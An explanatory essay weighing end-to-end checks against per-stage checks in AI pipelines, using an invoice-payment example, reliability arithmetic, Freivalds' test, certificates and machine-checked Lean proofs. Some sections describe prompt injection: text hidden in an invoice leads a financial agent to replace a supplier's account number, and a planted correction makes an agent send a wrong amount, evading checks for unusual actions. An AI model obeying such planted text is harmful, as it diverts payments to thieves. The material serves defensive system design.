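# Checking the final output of AI pipelines and agents: when it is enough and when it is not

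## What a pipeline is, and what a check on its output can do

A pipeline is a chain of AI models, agents and tools in which each stage works on what earlier stages produced. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions over several steps, and its tools are the programs through which it acts, such as a database query, a calculator or a banking interface. The recipient is the person or program that receives the final result and acts on it. Some pipelines are short. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies one with three stages: a planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task after seeing that proposal, and a critic reviews the executor's work and issues the final version. Other pipelines make dozens of calls to outside services. In both cases, the recipient often sees only the final output. There is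 some dispute about whether checking that output can make it reliable when any stage may have gone wrong.

### An invoice in five stages

A company might pay its suppliers through a pipeline. One stage reads a supplier's invoice and extracts the figures. The next looks up the supplier's bank details in the invoice, the company's mail and its supplier file. Another computes the amount to pay, and another writes a short summary for a manager, with the supplier, the amount and the account. The last stage makes the payment. Whether the manager reads the summary before or after the money leaves is an important design choice.

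The pipeline's final output is what it gives the recipient, in this case the summary. The end state is everything the run has changed in the world, including the payment, the ledger entry and any e-mail an agent sent, whether or not the summary mentions it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, draws the same distinction with a flight booking. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The trace is the full record of messages, tool calls, tool replies and intermediate files.

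An agent can reach the correct end state but deliver a wrong final output, or the reverse. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent tasks on simulated web services. They excluded two families of tasks that no model passed at full length, which left 219 failing runs on the longest chains. In 169 of these, the agent left the service in the correct end state and failed only on the answer it delivered. The equivalent in the invoice case is a correct payment with a wrong amount in the summary. Two of the nine simulated worlds account for 167 of the 169 runs, so the proportion is weak evidence about tasks in general.

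An endpoint check examines the final output or the end state without relying on the stages that produced it. It needs a specification, a statement of what a correct output must satisfy. Comparing the summary with the invoice and comparing the bank statement with the supplier file are both endpoint checks, though they would catch different errors.

### Error, manipulation and what the manager can see

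A stage can fail by accident, as when the reading stage misreads €1,840 as €7,840. It can also fail because someone manipulates it, usually through prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting agents while they run, describes almost exactly the invoice case. Text hidden in a legitimate-looking invoice causes a financial assistant to replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's, and employees cannot verify the details of every invoice at scale. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a failure of the boundary between data that informs a decision and authority that permits an effect.

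Planted text can change which action the agent takes, or it can leave the action alone and falsify a value. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives an example of the second kind in which a user wants to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false correction to the recorded total leads the agent to call the right tool and name the right colleague but send the wrong amount. The swapped bank details are also of this kind. The agent takes only actions the company expects, so a check for unusual actions finds none, and only a comparison with the true account number exposes the fraud.

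None of this is unique to AI. Victims reported $3 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) for 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a supplier or colleague by email. In an AI pipeline, a model reads the forged instruction instead of a person, and there may be no person who looks at the account number.

Whether a manager can catch a fault depends as much on the information they have as on the kind of fault. One manager has the invoice and a trusted record of the supplier's bank details, which the pipeline cannot alter, while another sees only the summary.

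| | The manager can check independently | The manager sees only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Error: a misread figure** | The invoice shows the right amount, so what is at stake is the time and attention the comparison takes. | A plausible wrong amount goes through, and the company is out of pocket until the supplier or an auditor notices. |
| **Manipulation: changed bank details** | The trusted record exposes the change, and the whole payment is at stake if the manager looks too late. | The summary may describe the payment accurately while the money goes to a thief, and nothing on the page contradicts it. |

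A manager can resolve the misread figure by checking it against the invoice alone. Checking the account number against the invoice does not show whether it is correct, because the attacker wrote on that document.

### Ten stages and one check

If a pipeline has n stages that each succeed independently with probability p, and a run comes out right only when every stage succeeds, then the run comes out right with probability pⁿ. According to an O'Reilly article, this rule comes from reliability engineering, where it is called Lusser's law. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time, the five-stage invoice pipeline comes out right in about 77% of runs. With ten such stages, the figure drops to about 60%.

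Making each step more reliable delays the decline in overall success but does not prevent it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that at 99% per step, ten steps succeed 90.4% of the time and a hundred steps 36.6%. Most published figures of this sort start from an assumed rate, but *GraphFlow* (2026), which presents a system for building automated workflows, uses a measured one. In its pilot, 97.08% of attempts to create orders in an electronic health record succeeded, which would give about 86% over five such calls and 74% over ten. These last two figures are again extrapolations that assume calls fail independently, because the pilot did not record every step of the workflow.

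Now add an endpoint check that catches 80% of wrong outputs and rejects no right one. Out of 1,000 runs of the ten-stage pipeline, about 599 give a right output and 401 a wrong one. The check rejects 321 of the wrong outputs and passes 80. The recipient therefore accepts 679 outputs, of which 599, or about 88%, are right. In general, if S is the pipeline's success rate and d the share of wrong outputs that the check catches,

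share of accepted outputs that are right = S / (S + (1 − S)(1 − d)),

which here is 0.599 / (0.599 + 0.401 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88.

A false acceptance occurs when a check passes a wrong output. Wang and colleagues write its probability as Pr(W) × Pr(V | W), the chance that the output is wrong times the chance that the check accepts a wrong output. The 80 false acceptances in the example are 20% of the wrong outputs, 8% of all runs and 12% of what the recipient accepts. The 12% is the error rate among the outputs the recipient uses, and it depends on the pipeline as well as on the check. With 20 stages at 95%, the same check leaves only 74% of accepted outputs right, while with ten stages at 99%, about 98% are right. For 99% of accepted outputs to be right with the original ten stages, the check would have to catch roughly 98.5% of wrong outputs.

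### What the figures assume

Independence is the most doubtful of the assumptions. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a more general rule, in which the pipeline's success rate is the product of each stage's success rate given that all earlier stages were correct. That rate can differ from the one the stage achieves on its own. If ten stages each fail in 5% of runs and no two ever fail in the same run, half of all runs contain a failure. If the stages always fail together, only 5% of runs do. So the pipeline's success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the 60% that independence gives is near the low end.

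The available measurements suggest that the product rule can be far too pessimistic. Wan and colleagues compared the success rates of their chains with the product of the success rates on the individual tasks. For chains of two tasks, the predicted and actual rates were nearly the same, at about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covered the last task and the earlier steps it depended on but did not require every intermediate answer. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, meaning that a model that copes with the early part of a simulated world tends to cope with the later part too. They do not say how much each contributes. It seems best to treat pⁿ as a baseline, as Wang and colleagues do.

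The arithmetic also depends on every stage error making the final output wrong. In practice, a later stage may correct an earlier mistake or spoil a right answer, and Barrak tracks these as "repair" and "harm". Which is more common varies. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined a run of a workflow in which several agents discuss school mathematics problems. Among 371 tasks with a readable first answer, 36 went from right to wrong before the final output and 6 went from wrong to right. This was only one run, with an older model, GPT-4.1, but it shows that extra stages can spoil more answers than they correct.

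Recovery makes a large difference when it works. In a small model by Wang and colleagues, a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of being contaminated by an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are clean. These parameters are invented, and evidence in the same paper suggests that real recovery is harder than a constant rate implies. A coding agent running on GPT-4 eventually produced a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit.

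The example also assumes a fixed detection rate, but the rate differs from one kind of fault to another. A check that recomputes the sum from the invoice would catch every misread figure but no changed account number. If four in five wrong outputs were misread figures, its detection rate would be 80%, yet it would miss every theft made by changing the account number. An attacker also has good reason to aim for the faults that the check misses. Overall accuracy can hide how badly a check does on wrong outputs. The check in the example gives the correct verdict in 92% of runs and still passes one wrong output in five. For this reason, Wang and colleagues want the detection rate measured on the errors the system actually makes.

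The last assumption is that the check never rejects correct outputs. If it rejected a tenth of them, the share of accepted outputs that are correct would fall only from 88% to 87%, but about 60 valid invoices in every 1,000 runs would go unpaid.

### Rejecting, repairing and undoing

An endpoint check by itself only rejects outputs. In the example, it raises the share of accepted outputs that are right from 60% to 88%, but there are still only 599 right outputs, and 321 runs produce nothing usable. If someone repaired every rejected output, 920 of the 1,000 would be right. People who calculate what checking achieves sometimes assume this repair happens. In the O'Reilly article, which puts a check after each agent, an agent with success rate p and a check with catch rate v have an effective success rate of p + (1 − p)v, or 99.8% when p is 98% and v is 90%. This formula is correct only if every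 failure the check catches ends in a correct output.

Wang and colleagues, comparing families of controls, list tests and model judges (language models that assess another model's work) as controls that detect problems but restore nothing. They also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of these runs, but the response never removed it. Because a sample of failed runs leaves out the repairs that worked, it cannot be used to estimate how often repair succeeds, but it does confirm that a deviation can be flagged without being fixed.

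The obvious repair is to run the pipeline again, but each new attempt gives the check another chance to pass something wrong. If the earlier attempt has already acted on the world, running the pipeline again may also repeat that action, such as paying the invoice twice. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery separately from competence at the task, including cases where an action has gone through but the confirmation is lost. Wang and colleagues report that simply trying again in that situation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of the benchmark's trials.

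Undoing an action is harder still. An operator can reset a test database, but nobody can unsend a message, and a payment falls somewhere in between. The company can ask the bank to recall the money, which is an example of what engineers call compensation, a further action that offsets the first, but this can fail too. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) says that in 2025 the bureau's recovery team started the process for freezing fraudulent transfers in 3,900 incidents, with $1.16 billion at stake, and froze $679 million, or 58%. These figures cover only the cases that reached the team, and freezing money does not by itself return it. The advice to victims is that "time is of the essence". A manager who compares the account number with the trusted record before the payment stage runs can prevent the loss, but the same comparison a week later can at best lead to a recall attempt.

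### Three views

There are roughly three views on where to put the effort. Some people think a good check on the final result is enough, however the result was produced. Others would check each stage's output before the next stage uses it. A third group would secure the pipeline itself, by limiting what any stage can do and what the text it reads can cause. They disagree on four points: whether an early error can still be found in the final output, whether a correct result is enough when the run may have done other things along the way, whether the check itself can be trusted, and whether the recipient is able to check and, if not, who is responsible for the outcome.

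## The case for checking only the final result

If a recipient can establish that a result is right, it does not matter who or what produced it, even if the pipeline contained a weak model, a broken tool or a stage controlled by an attacker. On this view, the effort should go into one good check at the end instead of checks at each stage. Computer scientists worked out this reasoning for networks and ordinary programs before language models existed, and mathematicians are now trying it on proofs from AI systems.

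### A file sent between two computers

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) contains the best-known version of this argument. Its main example is a "careful file transfer", in which computer B needs an undamaged copy of a file on computer A's disk. A program on A reads the file, communication software splits it into packets, the network carries the packets, and software on B passes the contents to a second program, which writes them to B's disk. Any of these steps can go wrong. The disk may return bad data, the software may make a mistake while copying, a processor or its memory may have a temporary fault, the network may lose, alter or repeat a packet, and either computer may crash halfway through.

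Saltzer and colleagues consider it uneconomical to reinforce every step, partly because every program involved would have to be correct, and the people who build the file transfer do not write all of them. Their alternative is "end-to-end check and retry". Computer A stores the file with a checksum, a short number that is calculated from the contents and will almost certainly differ if the contents differ. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums agree, the transfer is complete. If they differ, the program can start again.

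B has to read the copy back from the disk because a checksum of the data in memory would miss an error in the last step. Now suppose that engineers make the network perfectly reliable. That removes one of the five threats, and the program still needs its checksum for the other four. Once it has the checksum, a better network means fewer retries but has no effect on whether the file finally arrives intact. (An ordinary checksum guards only against accidents. An attacker can construct a different file with the same checksum, so protection against manipulation needs a cryptographic hash, which makes this infeasible.)

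Saltzer and colleagues also describe a real failure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where gateways, computers that pass packets from one network to the next, connected several local networks. The system verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that their data was safe. But the checksums didn't protect data while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied internally. Every link check still passed, and over time the fault corrupted source files of an operating system. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

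The same gap can exist in an AI pipeline. In the invoice example, a check could confirm that the stage computing the payment received exactly the figures that the reading stage sent, but it would not show whether the reading stage had misread the invoice.

### What the end-to-end argument claims

The argument, which is narrower than the slogan "check only the ends", concerns functions such as reliable delivery, encryption and the removal of duplicate messages. A system can provide these completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the ends, so the layers in between cannot provide them alone.

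Those layers should still correct some errors. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one packet in a hundred. A file of 100 packets would arrive whole in about 37% of attempts, and a file of 1,000 packets about once in 23,000. Some error correction inside the network is clearly worthwhile, but they treat the amount as a question of performance, and the correction need not be perfect. The same applies to long AI pipelines, where few runs may come out right. Checks at each stage would save enough runs to be worthwhile, while the check on the final output would still decide what the recipient accepts.

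Saltzer and colleagues call the argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", because where a function belongs depends on who or what receives the result. On a live phone call, delivering slightly damaged sound on time is better than delaying it, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat something. Someone who plays a recorded message later cannot ask, so accuracy along the way matters more. Similarly, accuracy within a pipeline matters less when a manager can query a doubtful invoice than when a payment program acts on whatever it receives.

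Another of their examples resembles the invoice case. Banks audit their accounts at a high level, which catches withdrawals from the wrong account as well as faults in the underlying database. Database faults therefore only need to be rare, and eliminating them entirely may not be worth the extra work.

The file transfer is easy to check because A still holds the original, and a copy is correct if it is identical. An AI pipeline usually produces something new, so the recipient has no original to compare it with.

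### Checking one answer at the time of use

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), dealt with this problem for ordinary programs. Tests on sample inputs leave open whether a program is right on the next input, and a proof that it is right on all inputs is hard to get. They proposed to check the one answer that the user is about to rely on. Let f be the function that a program P should compute, and x the user's input. A checker may run P on x and on other inputs of its own choosing. For a number k that the user picks, it must satisfy two conditions:

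- if P is right on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ;
- if P(x) differs from f(x), the checker accepts with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

The second condition holds for every program P, including one written to deceive. Blum and Kannan also want the checker to run much faster than the program, so that the checker can't just compute the answer again, perhaps with the same bug.

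One of their examples shows how a checker can test an answer that it could not have found itself. Two networks of points and lines are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose P answers that two networks are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to pick one of them, relabels its points at random and asks P whether the result is isomorphic to the first network. If P's original answer was right, a correct program will say yes whenever the coin picked the first network and no whenever it picked the second. If the two networks are isomorphic after all, the relabelled copy gives no information about which one was picked, so P's replies match the coin only half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance that a wrong answer has passed every one is less than one in a million.

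### Freivalds' test

The neatest case is older. In the late 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check a matrix product. Someone supplies three n × n matrices and claims that AB = C. The checker draws a random vector r, each entry 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

If the claim is true, the two sides always agree. If it is false, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The test passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the i-th. Once all the entries of r except the j-th are fixed, the i-th entry of Dr is a fixed number plus either zero or the non-zero entry of D, depending on whether the j-th entry of r is 0 or 1. At most one of these two sums can be zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2.

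A small example reaches this limit. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the supplier returns C with 51 as the last entry. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51). Of the four possible vectors, the two that end in 1 expose the error.

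Each repetition of the test with a fresh random vector halves the bound, so 20 trials pass a wrong product with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, multiplying A and B by the ordinary method takes n³ = 1 billion multiplications. Each trial multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, and each of these products takes about n² multiplications, so 20 trials take about 60 million, or 6% as many as the ordinary method. At n = 10,000, they take about 0.6% as many. If the checker draws the entries of r from a million different numbers instead of two, then by the same reasoning a single trial passes a wrong product with probability at most one in a million.

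The calculation assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded decimals, the checker has to allow a small tolerance and can miss errors that fall within it. Whoever supplies C must not know r in advance, or they could construct a wrong C that passes. If the recipient draws r after receiving C, the bound holds for every wrong C, whether it comes from a bug or an attack.

In the ten-stage pipeline, a check that caught 80% of wrong outputs left 12% of the accepted ones wrong. With a check that misses at most one wrong output in a million, fewer than one accepted output in a million would be wrong. Even if only 1% of runs came out right, the figure would be about one in 10,000. The case for checking only the result is strongest here, because the quality of the pipeline would determine how often the recipient had to try again but would hardly affect the reliability of what the recipient accepted.

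### Answers that come with evidence

Few tasks have a test as convenient as Freivalds', but in many others, whoever produces the answer can also supply a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes the answer easy to check. Cook's *Automation and Validation* gives examples for prime numbers, solutions of equations and optimization problems, and argues that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to someone who can identify the wrong 10%.

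For example, the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299 is 23. Two divisions confirm that 23 divides both numbers, but they don't rule out a larger common divisor. The certificate is the pair of multipliers −3 and 4, because −3 × 391 + 4 × 299 = 23. Any number that divides both 391 and 299 also divides the left side, so it divides 23 and cannot be larger than 23. This check takes a minute by hand, and it is valid even if the program that found the multipliers is full of bugs. Computer scientists call programs that deliver such evidence with every answer certifying algorithms.

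George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applies the idea to software from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that code may read and write only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the code itself what the proof must show, and a small program checks that the proof shows it. The recipient need not trust the supplier, the compiler or the network. If someone alters the code in transit, the proof will normally no longer match it and the check will fail. If the proof still matches, the altered code also obeys the policy and is safe to run. The check covers only this kind of safety, so a program that adds up invoices wrongly will still pass if it obeys the policy.

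Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum extend this to machine learning in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier, an ordinary algorithm that plays no part in producing the answer. The proof may be a single message or an exchange in which the model responds to the verifier's queries. In their experiments, the model computes a greatest common divisor and gives the multipliers as the proof.

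Their work rests on a distinction between average accuracy and soundness. A model that is right on 99% of inputs has good average accuracy over the inputs that somebody sampled. A user with one particular input cannot tell whether it belongs to the 99%, and an attacker will look for inputs in the 1%. Soundness is a property of the verifier, and it covers the worst case. If V is the verifier and s a small number, then

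for every input x and every prover, Pr(V accepts a wrong answer to x) ≤ s.

"Every prover" includes other models, badly trained models and models controlled by an attacker, so poor training does not make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. Training still matters, because a model that cannot prove its right answers will have them rejected and be of little use.

### Machine-checked mathematics

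Mathematics is now the most serious test of this approach. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks every step and rejects any that does not follow.

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports directing a group of AI agents for five weeks on consumer subscriptions. The agents produced more than 320,000 lines of Lean, mostly proofs of known theorems in number theory, and a chain of software and hardware that ends in a chip design. Under his Salt method, each request to an agent returns an implementation, a specification, a machine-checked proof that the implementation meets the specification, a set of tests, and a restatement of the specification in simpler terms. Nobody reads the proofs, and Hickey spends his time on statements and designs.

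Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. This is unsurprising because, as he points out, the record admits only proofs that the kernel has accepted. His ledger of other errors is more informative. In two weeks of the mathematical work, the kernel and the agents' checks on one another caught design errors that Hickey numbered up to 256. They included measured claims with the wrong scope, outdated citations and flaws in the statements awaiting proof. He has classified only the first 78, so it is unclear which kind was most common.

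The Salt method also relies on more than an endpoint check. A second agent verifies each piece of work, and others look for flaws in each design before anyone builds on it. Only part of the hardware came from designs that the kernel had checked. Of the 902 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) in the chip design Hickey first submitted, 288 came from those designs and 614 from hardware code that the agents wrote. The chip does not exist yet. This is one specialist's account of his own project, and Hickey does not claim that others would get the same results. He measured how much work verification added, then withdrew the figure the same day after another run changed it by a factor of 52.

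OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 is a rougher test, because only some of its results came with machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented work by an unreleased model, with Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and promised more. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

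The corrections began within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the error to an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts.

The sign error is a small example of a fault that passes from one piece of work to the next. A complete Lean proof of any of the three results would have exposed it, because the kernel also checks steps taken from other work, unless the author has declared them as assumptions. Showing that the Lean proofs separated the sound results from the unsound ones would require comparing correction rates for results with and without Lean proofs, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

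Mathematicians have largely reacted as the endpoint view would suggest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or repairable, but worries about the proofs without Lean verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The same article reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, of which only one had a formal proof. A reader who accepted only results with a Lean proof would therefore have set aside most of the relevant manuscripts, at least for now.

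### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

Two later announcements come closer to relying only on a check of the final result. On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. They checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which ran to 1,147 pages. They published about a million lines of Lean code, but the written proof remained private.

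On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that a group of independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and reported the next day that every step was valid. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford was nevertheless 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

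A few years ago mathematicians would have spent months reading such a proof before they believed it. If the endpoint view is right, they can now believe it first and learn from it later. They lose some understanding this way, and much of a proof's value lies in its explanation, but the result is no less correct.

### A proof of the wrong statement

Lean confirms that the code for the Riemann proof proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. Understanding AI is therefore not quite right to say that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. When the Hindustan Times article appeared, nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement. This check is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which states that the inputs at which a certain function equals zero all lie on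 one vertical line, apart from a known set of exceptions. A reader has to compare that sentence and the definitions behind it with the Lean code, and can leave the rest of the 17 million lines to the machine.

The main objection to relying on formal proofs is that a proof is only as good as the statement it proves, so someone must still read the specification. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Assumptions can cause similar trouble. Cook once examined collision-avoidance software with a formal proof of correctness and found that the proof assumed objects fly at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. He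 thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than a proof assistant is to accept a bad proof.

Sometimes the proof covers something other than what the recipient reads. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a written paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. The result is probably correct, but a mathematician who relies on an argument in the paper gets no assurance from the Lean proof.

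Hickey takes the objection seriously, and much of the Salt method responds to it. Work starts with a description of the goal in ordinary prose. Agents search it for gaps and contradictions, then question him about what he wants. The simpler restatement has to follow logically from the specification, and the kernel checks that it does. A reader of the restatement may therefore learn less than the agents proved, but never more. A person still has to judge whether the requirement was the right one.

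The objection does not defeat the view, since reading a specification is usually much less work than reading everything that has to satisfy it. A company that processes 10,000 invoices can also write one specification and use it for all of them. But the mathematical cases are unusually favourable. The Riemann hypothesis has had an agreed statement for more than 150 years, whereas few companies have written down everything that makes a payment correct. Whether a payment is correct also depends on facts about the world, such as which bank account belongs to the supplier. A program can prove that the account in the payment matches the one in the company's record, but somebody must have entered the right number there.

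### Validation by the people who use the system

*Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025), a position paper with no experiment, makes a related argument about business software built on agents. Both authors work at Monitaur, which sells AI governance tools, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

Benthall and Clark argue that a language model's general performance, however good, cannot show that a particular company's system works. The model's training data did not include the company's private circumstances, and the supplier may change the model later. The application's developers know only part of what its users need, so success depends on the users and those whose interests the system serves validating it against criteria from their own work. Benthall and Clark consider turning an organization's goals into tests the hard part, which is the specification problem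 again in an office setting.

They also conclude that once a company has good validation, it can often replace the large language model with something smaller, faster and easier to interpret, because the tests would show whether the replacement does the job. This fits the endpoint view, since a recipient who can judge the result is free to change whatever produces it.

Even so, Benthall and Clark want companies to monitor the whole process and its individual steps, not only the final result. For example, they would test critical data such as credit card numbers where it enters the system and where it leaves. Saltzer and colleagues could accept such tests as a way to avoid failed runs, but Benthall and Clark also treat them as part of establishing that the system is valid at all.

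### What the view requires

The argument holds only if the specification is complete. For a matrix product, AB = C is complete, since nothing else about C could be wrong. For an invoice, checking the amount and the account is not enough, because the company may already have paid it. Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar problem in networks. A network can remove duplicate messages that arise inside it, but when a program sends the same request twice, the two look like separate messages, and only the program has the information to detect the repetition. Likewise, the invoice check has to include a search of past payments, and someone has to think of adding it.

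The check must also take much less work than redoing the task, and the recipient must be able to run it before acting on the result. Freivalds' test and the multipliers for a common divisor easily meet this condition. A Lean proof is quick to check but may take a lot of work to produce, though AI is reducing that work. Nobody has a comparable test or certificate for a market report or a legal summary, so recipients rely on sample tests and model judges, which are imperfect.

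Finally, the pipeline must be able to do harm only through its output. A failed file transfer wastes some time, but the program can repeat it. Rejecting a payment summary, however, doesn't recover money that has already been sent. Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar limit in discussing encryption. Two programs can protect their messages by encrypting them at the ends, but this doesn't stop a misbehaving program from sending out information that it should keep secret. To prevent that, they would add encryption inside the network as a complement to encryption at the ends. In the invoice case, an agent could pay the right supplier the right amount and also email the supplier file to a stranger, and no check on the summary would reveal it.

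## The case for checking every stage

A stage check examines one stage's output before the next stage uses it. People who favour such checks argue that errors are easiest to spot and fix where they first occur. When the reading stage of the invoice pipeline misreads €1,840 as €7,840, the invoice is still at hand and a second reading fixes the mistake. Once the figure is in the manager's summary, anyone who doubts it has to find out which stage went wrong and repeat the work that followed.

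*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that analyse data, recommends routine checks so that errors can be "caught at their source before they cascade". An analysis can finish without an error message and still rest on a flawed assumption. When something does fail visibly, the failure often appears late and gives little evidence of which step caused it.

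Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs gives some support for checking every stage. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared much later. In 68 of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. Comparing each new claim with the available evidence might have stopped many of these failures, though nobody has rerun them with such a check.

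In the same data, however, restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restart would have repeated it.

### Ten stage checks against one endpoint check

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, a paper on agents that hand work to other agents, gives a formula for the effect of stage checks. If a stage succeeds with probability r and a check catches a share v of its errors, the stage's effective success rate is

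r′ = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v).

The product (1 − r)(1 − v) is the chance that the stage makes an error and the check misses it. With r = 0.95 and v = 0.8, this is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so each checked stage succeeds 99% of the time. Ten such stages all succeed in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of runs, compared with 60% without checks. This calculation uses the O'Reilly article's formula in another form, so it also assumes that every caught error is repaired. If the pipeline instead reruns a rejected stage until the check passes, about 90% of runs still succeed.

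The endpoint check in the earlier ten-stage example also caught 80% of wrong outputs, and 88% of the outputs it accepted were right. A company that reran the whole pipeline after each rejection would need about 1.5 runs per accepted output. Stage checks therefore improve accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Even that small difference depends on the assumption that the endpoint check has the same 80% chance of catching a wrong output however many errors it contains. If the check instead had an 80% chance of catching each stage's error separately, it would reject an output with two errors 96% of the time, and it would be exactly as accurate as stage checks with reruns. With either method, the share of accepted outputs that are right would be (0.95/0.96)ⁿ for n stages, and only the amount of work would differ.

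| | Accepted outputs that are right | Stage runs per accepted output | Checks per accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 stages, endpoint check** | 90% | 15 | 1.5 |
| **10 stages, stage checks** | 90% | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| **50 stages, endpoint check** | 59% | 385 | 7.7 |
| **50 stages, stage checks** | 59% | 52 | 52 |

A full rerun discards the correct work along with the error, and this waste grows quickly with the length of the pipeline. But checks also use compute. If all checks use the same amount, checking each of ten stages takes less compute overall than checking only the final output and rerunning everything after a failure only when a check uses less than about half as much as running a stage. A rule that compares two numbers easily meets this condition, but a model judge that rereads all the evidence may not.

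The comparison assumes that errors are independent, that a second attempt can succeed where the first failed, and that an endpoint check can detect an early error as well as a stage check can. People who favour stage checks would dispute the last assumption. Experiments on where to place checks can test it. If the assumption holds, the main advantage of stage checks is that they use fewer resources.

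Checking every stage also has an advantage over checking only the final output when a stage does something irreversible, such as making a payment. However, a company could get most of this benefit from one good check just before that stage.

### A bound without independence

Mittal's formula gives each stage's success rate, but multiplying those rates requires independence. Mittal therefore adds a bound that holds however the failures are related. The chance that at least one stage fails is never more than the sum of the stages' separate chances of failing:

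Pr(the run fails) ≤ (1 − r′₁) + (1 − r′₂) + … + (1 − r′ₙ).

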